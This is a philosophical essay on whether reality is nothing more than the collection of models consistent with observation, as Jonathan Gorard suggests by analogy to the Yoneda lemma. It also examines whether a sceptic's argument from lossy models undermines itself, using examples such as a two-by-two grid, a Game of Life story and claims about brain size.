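Jonathan Gorard, who worked with Wolfram, has suggested that the collection of all models consistent with our observations, together with the relationships between them, may be all there is to reality. He starts from the idea that no observation is free of theory, because the senses and the brain have already processed it. So he thinks it makes sense to discuss reality only relative to some model or set of models. Each model captures some features and leaves out others, but he argues that the whole collection, with those relationships, contains as much information as objective reality does.

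Gorard compares this to the Yoneda lemma, a theorem in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the relationships between them. The lemma implies that an object's relationships to all other objects of its kind completely determine its structure. Similarly, he expects that the words for "apple" in all possible languages, and the relationships between them, contain the concept of an apple.

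Several lossy models together can contain more information than any one of them. A cylinder can cast a round shadow or a rectangular one, depending on the direction of the light, and someone who sees both knows more about its shape than someone who sees only one. But a collection of models can still miss something. Suppose each cell in a two-by-two grid is black or white. One model gives the number of black cells in each row, and another gives the number in each column. If every number is one, the black cells lie on a diagonal, but the two models don't determine which diagonal.

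Another model could supply the missing detail, and Gorard does claim that all possible models together contain all the information. This is trivial if one of those models lists every cell. If they include only models that small minds inside the world can build, the claim is substantial but may be false, because all of those models might miss the same thing.

He also has to say which models belong to the collection. If it contains every model consistent with the observations so far, it contains models that contradict one another, such as Bohmian mechanics and many-worlds. If it contains only the accurate ones, something other than the models has to make them accurate. Even a collection that contained all the information about reality need not be reality, just as a perfect recording of a concert contains every sound but isn't the concert. The Yoneda lemma doesn't help, since it is about objects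 that already exist in the mathematical structure.

Gorard suggests testing his idea by trying to reconstruct the properties of apples from how people use the word "apple". Success would show that language contains a lot of information about apples. But language contains this information because people have seen and eaten apples, so success wouldn't show that apples consist of descriptions.

### Applying the argument to itself

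Although shminux declines to assume anything about the source of observations, the essay about Newton's laws starts from a physical universe and a small part of it that predicts the rest. The five-step argument starts the same way. Step 1, that a mind is a physical part of the world and smaller than it, is a claim about the world's structure. People learned it from anatomy, astronomy and other sciences, all of which use lossy models. If such models couldn't support any claims about structure, nobody would have a reason to believe step 1.

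The online essay *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion* argues that we should call a belief true to the extent that it predicts experience, because the usual idea of truth assumes an external reality before anyone has investigated whether there is one.

A reader replied with a story about two inhabitants of the Game of Life. One says that there is a complete list of the state of every cell in their universe at every moment. The other demands to hear the entries. The first can't recite them because the list is far too long for any inhabitant to store, but is still confident that the entries always follow the rules of the game. The first inhabitant is right, because a small part of a world can know that the whole exists and follows certain laws without containing a copy of it.

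The essay's author answered that the inhabitant had only inferred this from experience and shouldn't use it as a foundation for other knowledge, but agreed that, as a hypothesis, it could become almost certain as its predictions kept succeeding. That is enough for step 1, because people can then reach the view that they are small parts of a larger world as a well-tested conclusion, without assuming it from the start.

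So a sceptic can't use the argument to show that all claims about structure are unjustified. Anyone who accepted that conclusion would have to give up step 1, which the argument depends on. The conclusion might still be true, but the argument would give no reason to believe it.

The sceptic might respond that they never believed step 1 and only borrowed it from their opponents. Mathematicians do something similar when they assume that there is a largest prime number in order to derive a contradiction. The sceptic would be trying to show that science undermines itself by implying that minds are too limited to do science. This is a legitimate way to argue, but the contradiction has to follow from what the opponents believe. It doesn't here, because a scientist can believe both that all models leave things out and that some of the claims in them are true.

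Step 5 is narrower, since it concerns only fundamental structure. Whether step 1 conflicts with it depends on what "physical" means. If step 1 means that minds consist entirely of the fundamental entities of physics, it makes a claim about fundamental structure, which step 5 undermines. But the argument needs only the more modest claim that human thought depends on brains, and that brains are small. The evidence for that dependence, such as the effects of brain injuries and anesthetics, doesn't rely on what brains are ultimately made of. Even a constructive empiricist can accept that brains are much smaller than the world around them, because brains and much larger things, such as mountains, are observable.

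With this modest premise, the sceptic can consistently doubt all claims about fundamental structure. But they have relied on lossy models to establish a fact about brains, so they can't reject a claim about electrons or spacetime merely because it comes from a lossy model. They need a reason that applies to fundamental claims in particular. Two possible reasons are that different theories can make the same predictions and that no experiment can test every scale. But neither depends on minds being small, since unlimited memory and computing power would not remove either problem.
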